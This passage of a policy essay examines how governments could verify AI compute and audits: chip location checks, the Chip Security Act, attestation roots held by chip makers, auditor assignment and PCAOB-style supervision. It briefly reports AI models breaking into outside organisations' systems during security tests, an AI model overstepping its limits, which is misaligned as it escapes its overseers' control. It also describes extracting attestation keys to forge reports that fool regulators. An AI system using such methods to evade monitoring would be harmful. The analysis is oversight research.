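More recent proposals are at an early stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends starting with the simplest claim, which is the number of operations used to train a model, and adding seals and cameras to chips already in data centres. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a developer could in principle also show that it had not trained on a prohibited dataset, without revealing the model or the data, but attestation on AI accelerators needs more research before regulators can use it for such purposes.

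### Chip location and the Chip Security Act

Governments also want to know where chips are, mainly to stop smuggling. The leading proposal is to measure how quickly a chip replies to a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity.

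Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be congested.

The proof of identity is the weak point, because someone who extracted the chip's key could install it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia and run the chip itself in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead of a key. They report up to 100% accuracy in telling chips apart, but only in small tests.

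The US Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, that exported AI chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that an operator who expected an audit could move smuggled chips elsewhere beforehand.

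Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" as another option. These are presumably statements by companies, not signed reports from chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment.

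The Act's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive then renewed interest in controlling chip sales. Congress was still considering location trackers on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. The quoted requirement covers where chips are, not what they run, so regulators would still have no attested evidence about training.

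CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, favours checking chips' locations by signal and following up suspicious results with physical inspections. It describes the cost as manageable but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a government-certified third party run the landmark servers used in these checks. This would be sensible, because a chip maker has a conflict of interest: it gains little from discovering that its customers are smugglers. But it would also add another party that must be trusted to vouch for chips' locations, and there may be only one such operator.

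### Whose roots stand behind AI computing

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI accelerators. The host processors beside them come mainly from Intel, AMD and, increasingly, Nvidia itself. Most of the attestation that a regulator could use today therefore depends on a few companies' root keys.

| Hardware or service | Whose root | What the same company also provides |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accelerators | Nvidia | A verification service and the expected measurements for its firmware |
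| Intel host processors | Intel | The chips' certificates and a rating of whether each machine is up to date |
| AMD host processors | AMD | The chips' certificates and a list of revoked ones |
| Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | Amazon | The cloud in which they run |

A regulator can run its own verifier, but it will normally still get certificates or expected measurements from the maker. If it uses a cloud company's verification service, it has to trust that company too. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both operates the machines and signs the reports, so the reports are useless to a regulator who suspects Amazon, even if they are fine for a customer who trusts it. Google designs accelerators and runs most of them in its own data centres, so attestation for those would raise the same problem.

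*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the concentrated supply of accelerators as an advantage. It is one for counting chips, because inspectors can watch a few factories much more easily than hundreds. For attestation, it means that much of the industry fits Asad and colleagues' description of AMD's system, which replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

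Having separate makers for the host and the accelerator doesn't reduce this risk, because the combined report is sound only if both makers' parts are. Two auditors who each examine a whole company can catch each other's mistakes, but Intel vouches only for the host and Nvidia only for the accelerator. If each maker's part had an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, the combined report would have about a 2% chance of failing. Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which use Nvidia's own host processor, would avoid combining two makers' risks by relying on Nvidia for both parts.

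Foreign governments may not accept an American root. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China has no easy way to check this denial, and the United States would have the same problem with chips from a Chinese maker.

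Some treaty proposals therefore avoid relying on the chip makers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the parties install simple hardware built only for verification, and set up a data centre that both sides have checked. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a cluster to establish that the cluster ran no undeclared work. These approaches would take longer to deploy than attestation because they need equipment that data centres don't yet have.

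### Keys extracted from server processors

The most important attack for AI became public in October 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. An attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its ordinary software, both of which the owner of a data centre already has.

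With this access, the team extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust rating. They could then sign a report for any software on any computer, even one with no protection. To a regulator, the report would have appeared to come from a genuine, fully patched Intel machine running approved code.

The attack also defeated Nvidia's attestation, although the team had not broken into an Nvidia chip. Nvidia's system relies on the protected virtual machine on the host processor, SecurityWeek reports. Chuang and colleagues forged the host's report, so they could present the report of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's checks while running AI software with no protection. An operator could use the same trick to pass off reports from a few compliant machines as coming from the rest, and run something else on those.

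The team also attacked AMD's newest processors, but extracted only a signing key that belonged to a program inside the protected virtual machine, not the key that AMD's chip uses to sign its reports.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't correct the underlying weakness in processors it has already sold.

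This position is reasonable for the makers' intended customers. A bank renting a machine from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers and dishonest employees, and it can expect the company to guard the building. In AI governance, that company may be the one the regulator wants to check. The makers have therefore excluded the attacker who matters most to a regulator, a problem Shavit anticipated in planning for physical inspections.

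Some attacks don't need physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which an AMD Milan processor derives all its attestation keys. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the machine, including the ability to install old firmware. AMD's design was meant to prevent a flaw in old firmware from endangering newer keys, but an attacker with the underlying secret can forge a report for any firmware version. A regulator would therefore gain no protection by accepting only the latest firmware.

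Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD asked them to keep the first part confidential until 12 May and published a security notice. Asad and colleagues report that AMD has patched the initial flaw.

An attacker can also forge a report without taking a key. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, misled AMD's security processor during startup and could then read and change the protected memory and forge reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a malicious cloud host could carry out the attack from software with a 100% success rate.

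AMD does sometimes fix problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a separate flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor. AMD released updates for several generations of server processors. But a regulator can't rely on a maker to provide fixes that it doesn't feel obliged to make.

### One chip's key or the maker's root

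An attacker who extracts the key of a single chip can use it to sign forged reports about any machine, and a verifier that accepts any genuine AMD processor will accept them. But the forged reports will normally all carry the same chip identifier. If an operator used one key to invent 5,000 machines, a verifier that kept records would see 5,000 reports from one chip, and AMD could then revoke that chip's certificate.

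AMD also offers cloud companies a different kind of key, which signs reports that leave out the chip's identifier, because some of these companies don't want others to recognise individual chips. A regulator who wanted to count chips would have to refuse such reports. Since TEE.fail, some services have started to accept only processors they know are in secure buildings.

A flaw that affects a whole generation of chips is harder to contain. An operator with 5,000 vulnerable chips could extract the key from each and sign forged reports with 5,000 genuine identifiers, so checking for duplicates would no longer reveal the forgery. The safest response would be to stop accepting reports from that generation, but this would also exclude honest operators who own the same chips.

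The theft of a maker's root key would be worse still. The thief could certify chips that don't exist, each with a new identifier, without owning any of the maker's hardware. Verifiers could no longer tell these from real chips, so they would have to doubt every honest operator's reports too. This would resemble the eMudhra compromise, but it would affect a much larger share of the market.

No one is publicly known to have stolen the attestation root key of AMD, Intel or Nvidia. AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign the keys for each processor family. This is good practice, though eMudhra's keys also came from such hardware. Chip makers have lost other signing keys. In 2022 extortionists leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and other criminals used them to make malicious software look like Nvidia's.

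If a chip maker's root key leaked, the maker could in principle create a new root and issue new certificates for its genuine chips, because it has records of their keys. Nobody else could do this, so the owner of an Nvidia chip couldn't switch to another issuer the way a website owner can switch to another certificate authority.

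## Whether tying each auditor or attester to named parties would help

Browsers could have contained the DigiNotar break-in by accepting the company's certificates only for Dutch domains. A regulator could similarly accept each AI auditor's reports only on the developers assigned to it, and each attester's signatures only for chips in a register. This would stop a developer from searching for a weak auditor. It wouldn't make the assigned auditor better at its work, and where one company makes most of the chips, the regulator would depend on that company almost as much as before.

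### Comparisons already in print

Several writers have compared parts of AI assurance with the CA system. Edgeless Systems, which sells software for protected computing, describes processor makers as the CAs of attestation, like Let's Encrypt on the web. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes copying the web's system by issuing signed, revocable certificates for high-risk AI systems, each containing a fingerprint of the audit evidence. Insurers, regulators and operators would all see the same official status, which is convenient but makes them all depend on whoever publishes it.

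At least one CA, DigiCert, wants to do this work itself. Trzupek's DigiCert slides, *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, give the example of a hospital scanner that runs an AI model. In the example, DigiCert checks the scanner's attestation, and the regulator relies on DigiCert.

In *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, Ivezic (2026) uses a different precedent for auditors, the assessors who check whether businesses protect payment card data. Major breaches showed that businesses that passed did not always stay secure, and the card industry's standards council tightened its supervision of the assessors. Ivezic expects that any evaluator chosen and paid by a developer will end up reflecting that developer's interests, and wants an official body to inspect and discipline evaluators.

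Zeltser makes the broadest comparison in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, which recommends three protections for any system of delegated trust: a record of what each vouching party has issued, credentials that expire quickly, and penalties for misconduct. It does not include limits on scope. The web's history partly supports that omission, since the web has coped for 15 years with few such limits. But the web had public logs in which victims could recognise forgeries, and browser makers who could remove a CA within hours. AI auditing has neither, so limits on scope may matter more there.

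### Five auditors and six developers

An invented example has five auditors and six developers. Each auditor has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, meaning it would give a clean report to a developer that doesn't deserve one. The auditors fail independently.

If the regulator accepts any auditor's report on any developer, there are 5 × 6 = 30 pairs in which a failure could produce a false pass. This is the attack surface that Kasten and colleagues used for CAs, with developers in place of domains. A developer with something to hide needs to find only one failed auditor, and the chance that there is at least one is

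1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

If the regulator accepts only one named auditor for each developer, there are six auditor-developer pairs, and the chance that a particular developer's auditor has failed is 0.05. If each developer needs clean reports from two named auditors, the chance that both have failed is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

The 23% figure assumes that the developer can tell which auditor has failed. If it chose blindly, its chance of a false pass would be 5%, the same as with an assigned auditor. Assignment therefore helps only by stopping developers from seeking out a lenient auditor, and it helps more when lenient auditors are easier to spot. Developers probably can spot them, from published reports, from other developers, or from what each auditor asks to see before it signs a contract.

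Assignment also doesn't prevent one auditor's failure from affecting many developers. Suppose one auditor covers four of the six developers, and two others cover one each. The average number of developers with a failed auditor is still 0.3 a year, but there is a 5% chance that at least four have one at the same time. If the regulator spread the six developers over all five auditors, that chance would be about 0.07%.

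### When auditors fail together

Two auditors may miss the same problem because they use the same tests. Let *g* be the probability of such a shared fault, *q* the probability that an auditor fails for reasons of its own, and *k* the number of auditors who must all approve. The probability of a false pass is then

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *q*^*k*

With *g* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.05, this gives 0.069 for one assigned auditor and 0.022 for two.

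| Whose report the regulator accepts | Pairs in which one failure is enough | Chance of a false pass, independent failures | Chance with a 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five auditors | 30 | 23% | 24% |
| One assigned auditor | 6 | 5% | 6.9% |
| Two assigned auditors, who must agree | 0 | 0.25% | 2.2% |

A third auditor would reduce the 2.2% only to 2.0%, while halving the shared fault would reduce it to 1.2%. So once a developer has two auditors, a regulator would do better to make them use different tests than to add another auditor.

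In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply a formula of the same form, borrowed from reliability engineering, to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the auditing systems share a component with the system they audit, such as the underlying model, adding more of them never reduces the chance of a miss below the chance of a fault in that component.

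Ghanem and Al-Bander cite two results suggesting that shared faults are common. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. In a more recent study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Shared components therefore can't fully explain shared faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same hard cases, so even well-separated auditors will share some faults.

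Their own calculation gives a more dramatic result. When a company audits an AI agent using its own audit team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, the audit reports just 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have causes in common with the first agent, and that the internal team reports a problem 60% of the time. Real values could be quite different. The warning is still relevant to audit firms, which will be tempted to examine a developer's systems with the developer's own models.

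Involving a second organisation does not always add a full second check. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests it ran with Irregular, an outside evaluator. Ivezic reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environments connected to the internet, and that neither company noticed.

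### What a second auditor costs

A second auditor reduces the chance of a false pass but increases the chance of any failure that one auditor can cause alone. Suppose each auditor independently has a 5% chance a year of leaking a developer's secrets. With two auditors, the chance of a leak rises from 5% to 9.75%. Likewise, if both auditors must approve and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe developer, nearly one safe developer in ten will fail.

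Requiring several approvals also helps less if each one covers something different. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should need approvals from several independent authorities before it takes an important action, as a professional might need a licence from one body and a test result from another. No single authority could then approve an action alone. But only one authority would check each requirement, so no other authority would challenge a false approval.

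Regulators should therefore reserve second auditors for claims where a false pass would do the most harm, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The second auditor could repeat only that part of the audit, using its own tests, and wouldn't need to see the developer's other secrets.

### Who should choose the auditor

A bank can use a CAA record to name which CAs may issue certificates for its domain, which helps protect it from false ones. But an AI developer may benefit from a false audit report, so a similar system for AI auditing should not let the developer choose the auditor.

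*The WebPKI's Moral Hazard Problem* argues that the people who make security decisions about certificates suffer little from bad decisions, while those who suffer most have almost no say. Browser makers are a partial exception because they can lose users, which gives them some reason to act for the public. Frontier AI has no comparable company between the developer and the public. An insurer might come close, but otherwise a regulator would have to represent the public.

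The best evidence on who should choose comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator. Plants normally hired and paid their own auditors. Some audits cost only $200–300, less than it would have cost to take the readings, so some auditors had evidently not taken them all. The experiment covered 473 plants, and for half of them it changed four things:

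- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

At the plants that still chose their auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, such readings were about 80% less common. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports.

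Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firms did better work under the new one. So the auditors were capable of honest work, and the new terms got them to do it. This is encouraging for AI, where a regulator would have to rely on much the same few auditors whatever the rules.

However, the experiment tested the four changes together, so its results don't show how much assignment achieved by itself. The experiment would also be harder to copy in AI. A technical agency can check an auditor's reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney a week later, but much of an AI audit is a judgement about people and procedures. A checker could repeat an auditor's model tests, but only if the developer kept the exact version the auditor used.

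In AI, a regulator that assigned every auditor would become a single point of failure. If developers captured it, or a government wanted a favoured company to pass, it could assign lenient auditors. A public random draw from a list of qualified auditors would make this harder. Fixed fees matter too, because an assigned auditor that could set its own price might demand a large payment from a developer in return for not giving it a bad report.

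Brundage and colleagues list several parties other than the developer who could pay for audits: insurers, a fund run by the regulator, business customers, or the whole industry through a levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend a model yet because there is so little evidence. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. But insurance policies normally cap payouts, so an insurer has less reason to care about a catastrophe whose losses would far exceed the cap. For catastrophic risks, a levy with random assignment of auditors looks like the better choice, and it is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

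Current law falls short of this on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for an auditor's independence. The scale runs from 0, for a company that reviews itself, to 3, for an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays and that has enforceable rights of access. An auditor under the Illinois law would score 2, because the developer hires and pays it.

### Rotation, specialisms and countries

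Rotation makes the developer change auditors every few years but still lets it choose each one. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reports were still common because each new firm also wanted the plant's business.

Rotation makes more sense when someone other than the developer assigns the auditors. In the invented example, suppose a bad auditor stays bad for five years. With a permanent assignment, a developer has a 5% chance of five bad audits. Changing auditors every year raises the chance of at least one bad audit to 23%, but lowers the chance that all five are bad to about three in ten million. Each new auditor may also find what the last one missed. However, all five auditors eventually learn the secrets of all six developers, and each spends part of every year learning how a new developer works.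 A change every three to five years would probably be a better compromise.

A regulator could also limit each auditor to the claims it is good at checking. Apollo Research might cover deception, and SecureBio, another specialist evaluator, biological risks. If one of them failed, its clients could still rely on their results from the others. But if each auditor has a 5% chance of failing, a developer that needs four specialist reports has about a 19% chance of getting at least one from a failed auditor. Specialists could also miss dangers that arise from a combination of weaknesses, so somebody would have to take responsibility for the overall assessment.

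Limits by country worked reasonably well for the French state's CA, because its customers were mostly in France. They would help less with frontier AI, because so many leading developers belong to American companies. An auditor limited to American companies could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though not France's Mistral or any Chinese developer. National limits will probably arise anyway, because China restricts the transfer of important data abroad and the United States can block deals that give certain countries access to AI data and technology. An auditor may therefore be unable to audit both American and Chinese developers.

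Whichever limits a regulator chooses, it has to enforce them itself, by refusing reports that break them.

### A chip maker's root already has limits

A rule limiting each chipmaker to vouching for its own chips would not reduce the risk, because attestation already has this restriction, which the web never had. A verifier checks each chip against its own maker's root, so AMD's root can vouch only for AMD's processors and Nvidia's only for Nvidia's hardware. Suppose a register contains 1,000 chips, 850 from one maker, 100 from another and 50 from a third. If every root could vouch for every chip, there would be 3,000 pairs of root and chip at risk. There are already only 1,000, and the rule would remove none of them, so the theft of the largest maker's root key would still affect 850 chips.

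A verification service from another company doesn't necessarily reduce this dependence. Intel offers a service that checks a processor and the Nvidia accelerators attached to it. Intel's service examines the processor's evidence but sends the accelerators' evidence to Nvidia's service, so Nvidia still decides whether its own hardware passes. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the general point that attestation moves trust to the hardware maker and the verifier without removing the need for it.

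Limits by maker also don't help if the maker is dishonest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the design of attestation can't prevent a maker and a spy agency from producing valid reports together. They could add a fake chip to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing, though they wouldn't necessarily be able to read what genuine chips were doing.

### Batches, sites, purposes and expiry dates

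A verifier can set narrower limits than the maker does. *Concise TA Stores (CoTS)* (Wallace, Housley and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a format for a verifier's list of trusted roots in which each root can have constraints. These are probably the closest thing in attestation to name constraints on the web. The verifier enforces them, so a compromised attester can't ignore them.

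Attesters could be constrained by batch. For switch trays, the units that connect the chips in a rack, Nvidia has separate intermediate CAs for its manufacturing facilities, all under one root. It publishes the intermediates for each product on its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page. A regulator could record which intermediates certified the equipment in a building and accept no others there. If a thief stole one facility's key, the regulator would need to re-examine only the equipment from that facility.

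The narrowest version is a register that lists each chip and its public key. This would even limit the damage from a stolen root key, because the thief could certify imaginary chips but couldn't add them to the register. But someone would have to keep the register accurate. An AMD processor's signing key changes with its firmware, so each firmware update would require a new entry. A register also wouldn't stop an operator from using keys extracted from its own registered chips.

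Limits by site address that problem more directly, because extracting a key usually requires physical access. An ordinary attestation report shows what code a machine started but not where the machine is. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe an Intel design that adds the data-centre operator as a second voucher:

1. The operator collects the identifiers of the machines it owns.
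2. Each machine generates a new identity when the operator installs it.
3. The operator signs a token stating that this identity belongs to its inventory.
4. The machine includes the identity in every attestation report, and the verifier checks that it matches the token.

According to Flashbots, a blockchain research company, Google already has a registry where anyone can check whether a protected machine with an Intel processor belongs to Google.

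*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes Flashbots' own design, which goes further. It combines evidence from the processor and a separate security chip in the same machine, and checks that their measurements agree. It also measures response times, because a machine that secretly forwards requests to another machine elsewhere will answer more slowly.

Like Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, these designs are of little use to a regulator who suspects the cloud company, because the company would be vouching for itself. The company could also sign a machine's token and then take the machine out of the building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that the machine would keep passing until the token expired or the company updated its records. A government inspector who had counted and sealed the machines could perhaps sign the tokens instead, although Intel designed the signing role for the owner.

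Short-lived tokens would limit this kind of cheating. If tokens last 90 days and an operator moves a machine at a random time, the machine will keep passing checks for another 45 days on average. With weekly tokens, this falls to three and a half days. But honest operators would then need new tokens from the signer every week, and if the signer stopped work, all their machines would begin to fail checks within days.

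A regulator could also limit a maker's root by purpose, for example by trusting Nvidia to confirm that a chip is genuine but letting another body decide which firmware is acceptable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that the parties to a treaty would probably need a secure way to revoke the chip designer's usual authority to sign firmware updates. Of these limits, this one reduces the maker's own power the most, and it doesn't require different chips if the existing ones can report their firmware accurately. The parties would still rely on the maker's hardware for those reports.

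### A second kind of evidence

The most obvious way to reduce reliance on one maker is to have somebody else vouch for the same chip. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre designs, allows a device to have several identity owners at once, each with its own root, and a verifier can ask for a certificate from whichever owner it trusts. A regulator could then certify chips itself after inspecting them. But Nvidia's documentation (2026) for one of its security components rules out attestation certificates from anyone but Nvidia.

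Even where a second root is possible, both parties vouching for the chip would depend on the same silicon. If a flaw let the operator make the chip sign a false report, both certificates could support it. This shared dependence makes *g* large in the formula, and the second party would protect mainly against the loss or theft of the maker's root key.

Evidence from outside the chip shares fewer of the chip's faults. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a separate device called an Interlock, which would check an accelerator's work without relying on the accelerator's internal parts. The proposal is meant partly for treaties, where governments may have no organisation they would all trust to look inside their AI programmes.

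Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the developer's computations in another data centre and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that this is difficult between rival governments because both would have to trust the second data centre, including every company that supplied its chips and memory. Open-source processors might be easier to inspect, but they are far slower than the best AI hardware. Agreeing on a suitable facility could also take years. If the second data centre used the same maker's chips as the first, a backdoor in those chips could corrupt both results.

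A second kind of evidence is more useful than any limit on the maker's root, but it takes longer to obtain. In the meantime, power meters, purchase records and physical inspections could provide cruder checks. They could expose a large group of chips that the operator had left out of its reports, though they can't show exactly which program ran.

### Few vouchers or many

Keeping the number of AI auditors small protects secrets, because each extra organisation with access to a developer's model files is another target for thieves. It also makes supervision easier. A regulator supervising five auditors could repeat part of every audit, as the technical agency did in Gujarat, but with 50 it would have to rely more on paperwork.

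The supply of skilled staff also limits the number of auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's institute had more than 100 technical staff. If 300 specialists were divided equally, five auditors would have 60 each, but 20 auditors would have only 15 each, too few to audit a large developer thoroughly.

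The case for many auditors is that they bring different methods and that a regulator can dismiss a bad one and still have enough others to use. Brundage and colleagues advise policymakers to consider training more auditors or encouraging new ones if the market becomes too concentrated.

Limiting whom each auditor can assess makes a large pool of auditors safer. In the invented example, if a developer could go to any auditor, increasing the number of auditors from five to 20 would raise the chance that at least one had failed from 23% to 64%. If each developer is assigned an auditor, its risk stays at 5% however many auditors there are. The web had the worst combination, with hundreds of CAs and no limits on scope. A regulator that assigns auditors can add new ones without giving developers more chances to find one that would wrongly pass them.

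But six developers with two auditors each can employ at most 12 auditors at a time, and fewer if some auditors have several clients. The others would need different work to stay in business, such as auditing smaller AI companies, which would also make them less dependent on any one frontier developer. Four to eight well-staffed auditors, with the regulator assigning two of them to the most dangerous claims, seems a realistic target for the next few years.

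A regulator has no such choice with attesters, because the chip market determines how many there are. It could ask developers to use chips from several makers, but if each maker vouches only for its own chips, a false report from any one maker could still conceal a forbidden training run. Having more makers would reduce the damage from losing one, but properly checking each maker's reports would still require a second kind of evidence.

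## Detecting and replacing a failed AI auditor or attester

Even a regulator that assigned auditors carefully would sometimes end up with a bad one. Somebody would have to spot the problem, stop accepting the auditor's reports and find its clients a replacement. On the web, outsiders spot false certificates in the public logs, browser makers can reject a failed CA within hours, and its customers can often switch to another CA the same day. The closest working model for AI auditing is the supervision of company auditors in the United States, which is slower than the web's system but has handled the removal of both a giant firm and a small one.

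### A public log of audit reports

A log for AI audits could use the same tree of fingerprints as the certificate logs:

1. When a developer hires an auditor, the auditor adds an entry with both names, the date and the scope of the work.
2. When the auditor delivers its report, it adds a random string to each paragraph, takes the paragraph's fingerprint, combines all the fingerprints into one root and puts the root in the log.
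3. The developer publishes its redacted copy, with the random strings for the visible paragraphs and the fingerprints of the hidden ones.
4. Readers recalculate the root. If it matches the log, the developer has not changed a word of the visible text.
5. If the auditor withdraws or corrects the report, it adds a new entry, and the old one stays.

The random strings prevent readers from guessing a short hidden paragraph and testing the guess against its fingerprint.

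This would be useful in Illinois, where developers redact the auditor's reports themselves. They must keep the full report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A court that obtained the stored copy could use the log to confirm that it matches the report the auditor delivered.

If a developer dismissed a critical auditor halfway through a job, the entry made at the start would reveal it. US public companies must already report an auditor's resignation or dismissal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days, according to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024). Normally they must also attach a letter in which the auditor states whether it agrees with the company's account.

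But a log can't show that an auditor's opinion is wrong. Hardly anyone outside an AI developer knows whether its safeguards work, and the developer won't complain about a false pass. Readers would notice if two auditors reached different conclusions about the same model, but with one auditor per developer, they would have nothing to compare.

A log of attestation reports could reveal the same chip identifier in two places at once. An honest owner could recognise a forged report because they know where the chip is, much as a domain owner can recognise a forged certificate for their domain. But in AI governance, the owner is often the suspect. The log would also reveal how many chips each company has, so operators would probably accept it only if regulators alone could read it.

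### Incidents, insiders and repeat audits

A safety incident can cast doubt on an audit that the developer passed. According to Cooley, the Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Both offices also receive the redacted audit reports, so they could check whether the auditor had examined the safeguard that failed. This check wouldn't prove that the auditor was careless, since the developer may have changed the system after the audit, and it is possible only after something has gone wrong.

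Insiders can raise the alarm sooner. In May 2024 the SEC charged BF Borgers with fraud (SEC, 2024). The audit firm had hundreds of small public companies as clients. Its staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The staff who changed the dates knew about this, but nobody could have detected it by reading the finished reports.

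Brundage and colleagues suggest bounties for people who reveal that a developer has hidden something important from its auditor. Audit bodies' employees should have the same incentive, along with legal protection. The Illinois law protects whistleblowers, but it follows California's law, which was designed around developers' own employees.

A regulator could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues mention as a way to inspect auditors. But with so few frontier developers, the regulator would learn slowly. Suppose an auditor does two audits a year and one in five of its audits is seriously deficient. Even if the second auditor repeated every audit perfectly, the regulator would have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of finding nothing wrong in the first year and about an 11% chance of finding nothing wrong in five years. A regulator would therefore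 have to study how an auditor did its work as well as whether its conclusions were correct.

### How the PCAOB inspects company auditors

In the United States, this is the job of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues use it as the model for their proposed "auditor of auditors". An inspection works roughly as follows:

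1. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.
2. Its inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky, and review the work.
3. They record a serious deficiency if the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed.
4. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft of the inspection report.
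5. The PCAOB publishes the report, but keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality control secret for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, they stay secret.

The test in step 3 would work well for AI because the inspectors don't need to know whether the auditor's conclusion was right. The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean a company's accounts were wrong. An inspector of AI auditors could likewise find that an auditor had tested the wrong version of a model, or had believed the developer's claims without checking them, without deciding whether the model was safe.

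Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

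Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported deficiency rates of 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. These rates are still high for an old profession with detailed standards, and AI auditors will probably do worse at first.

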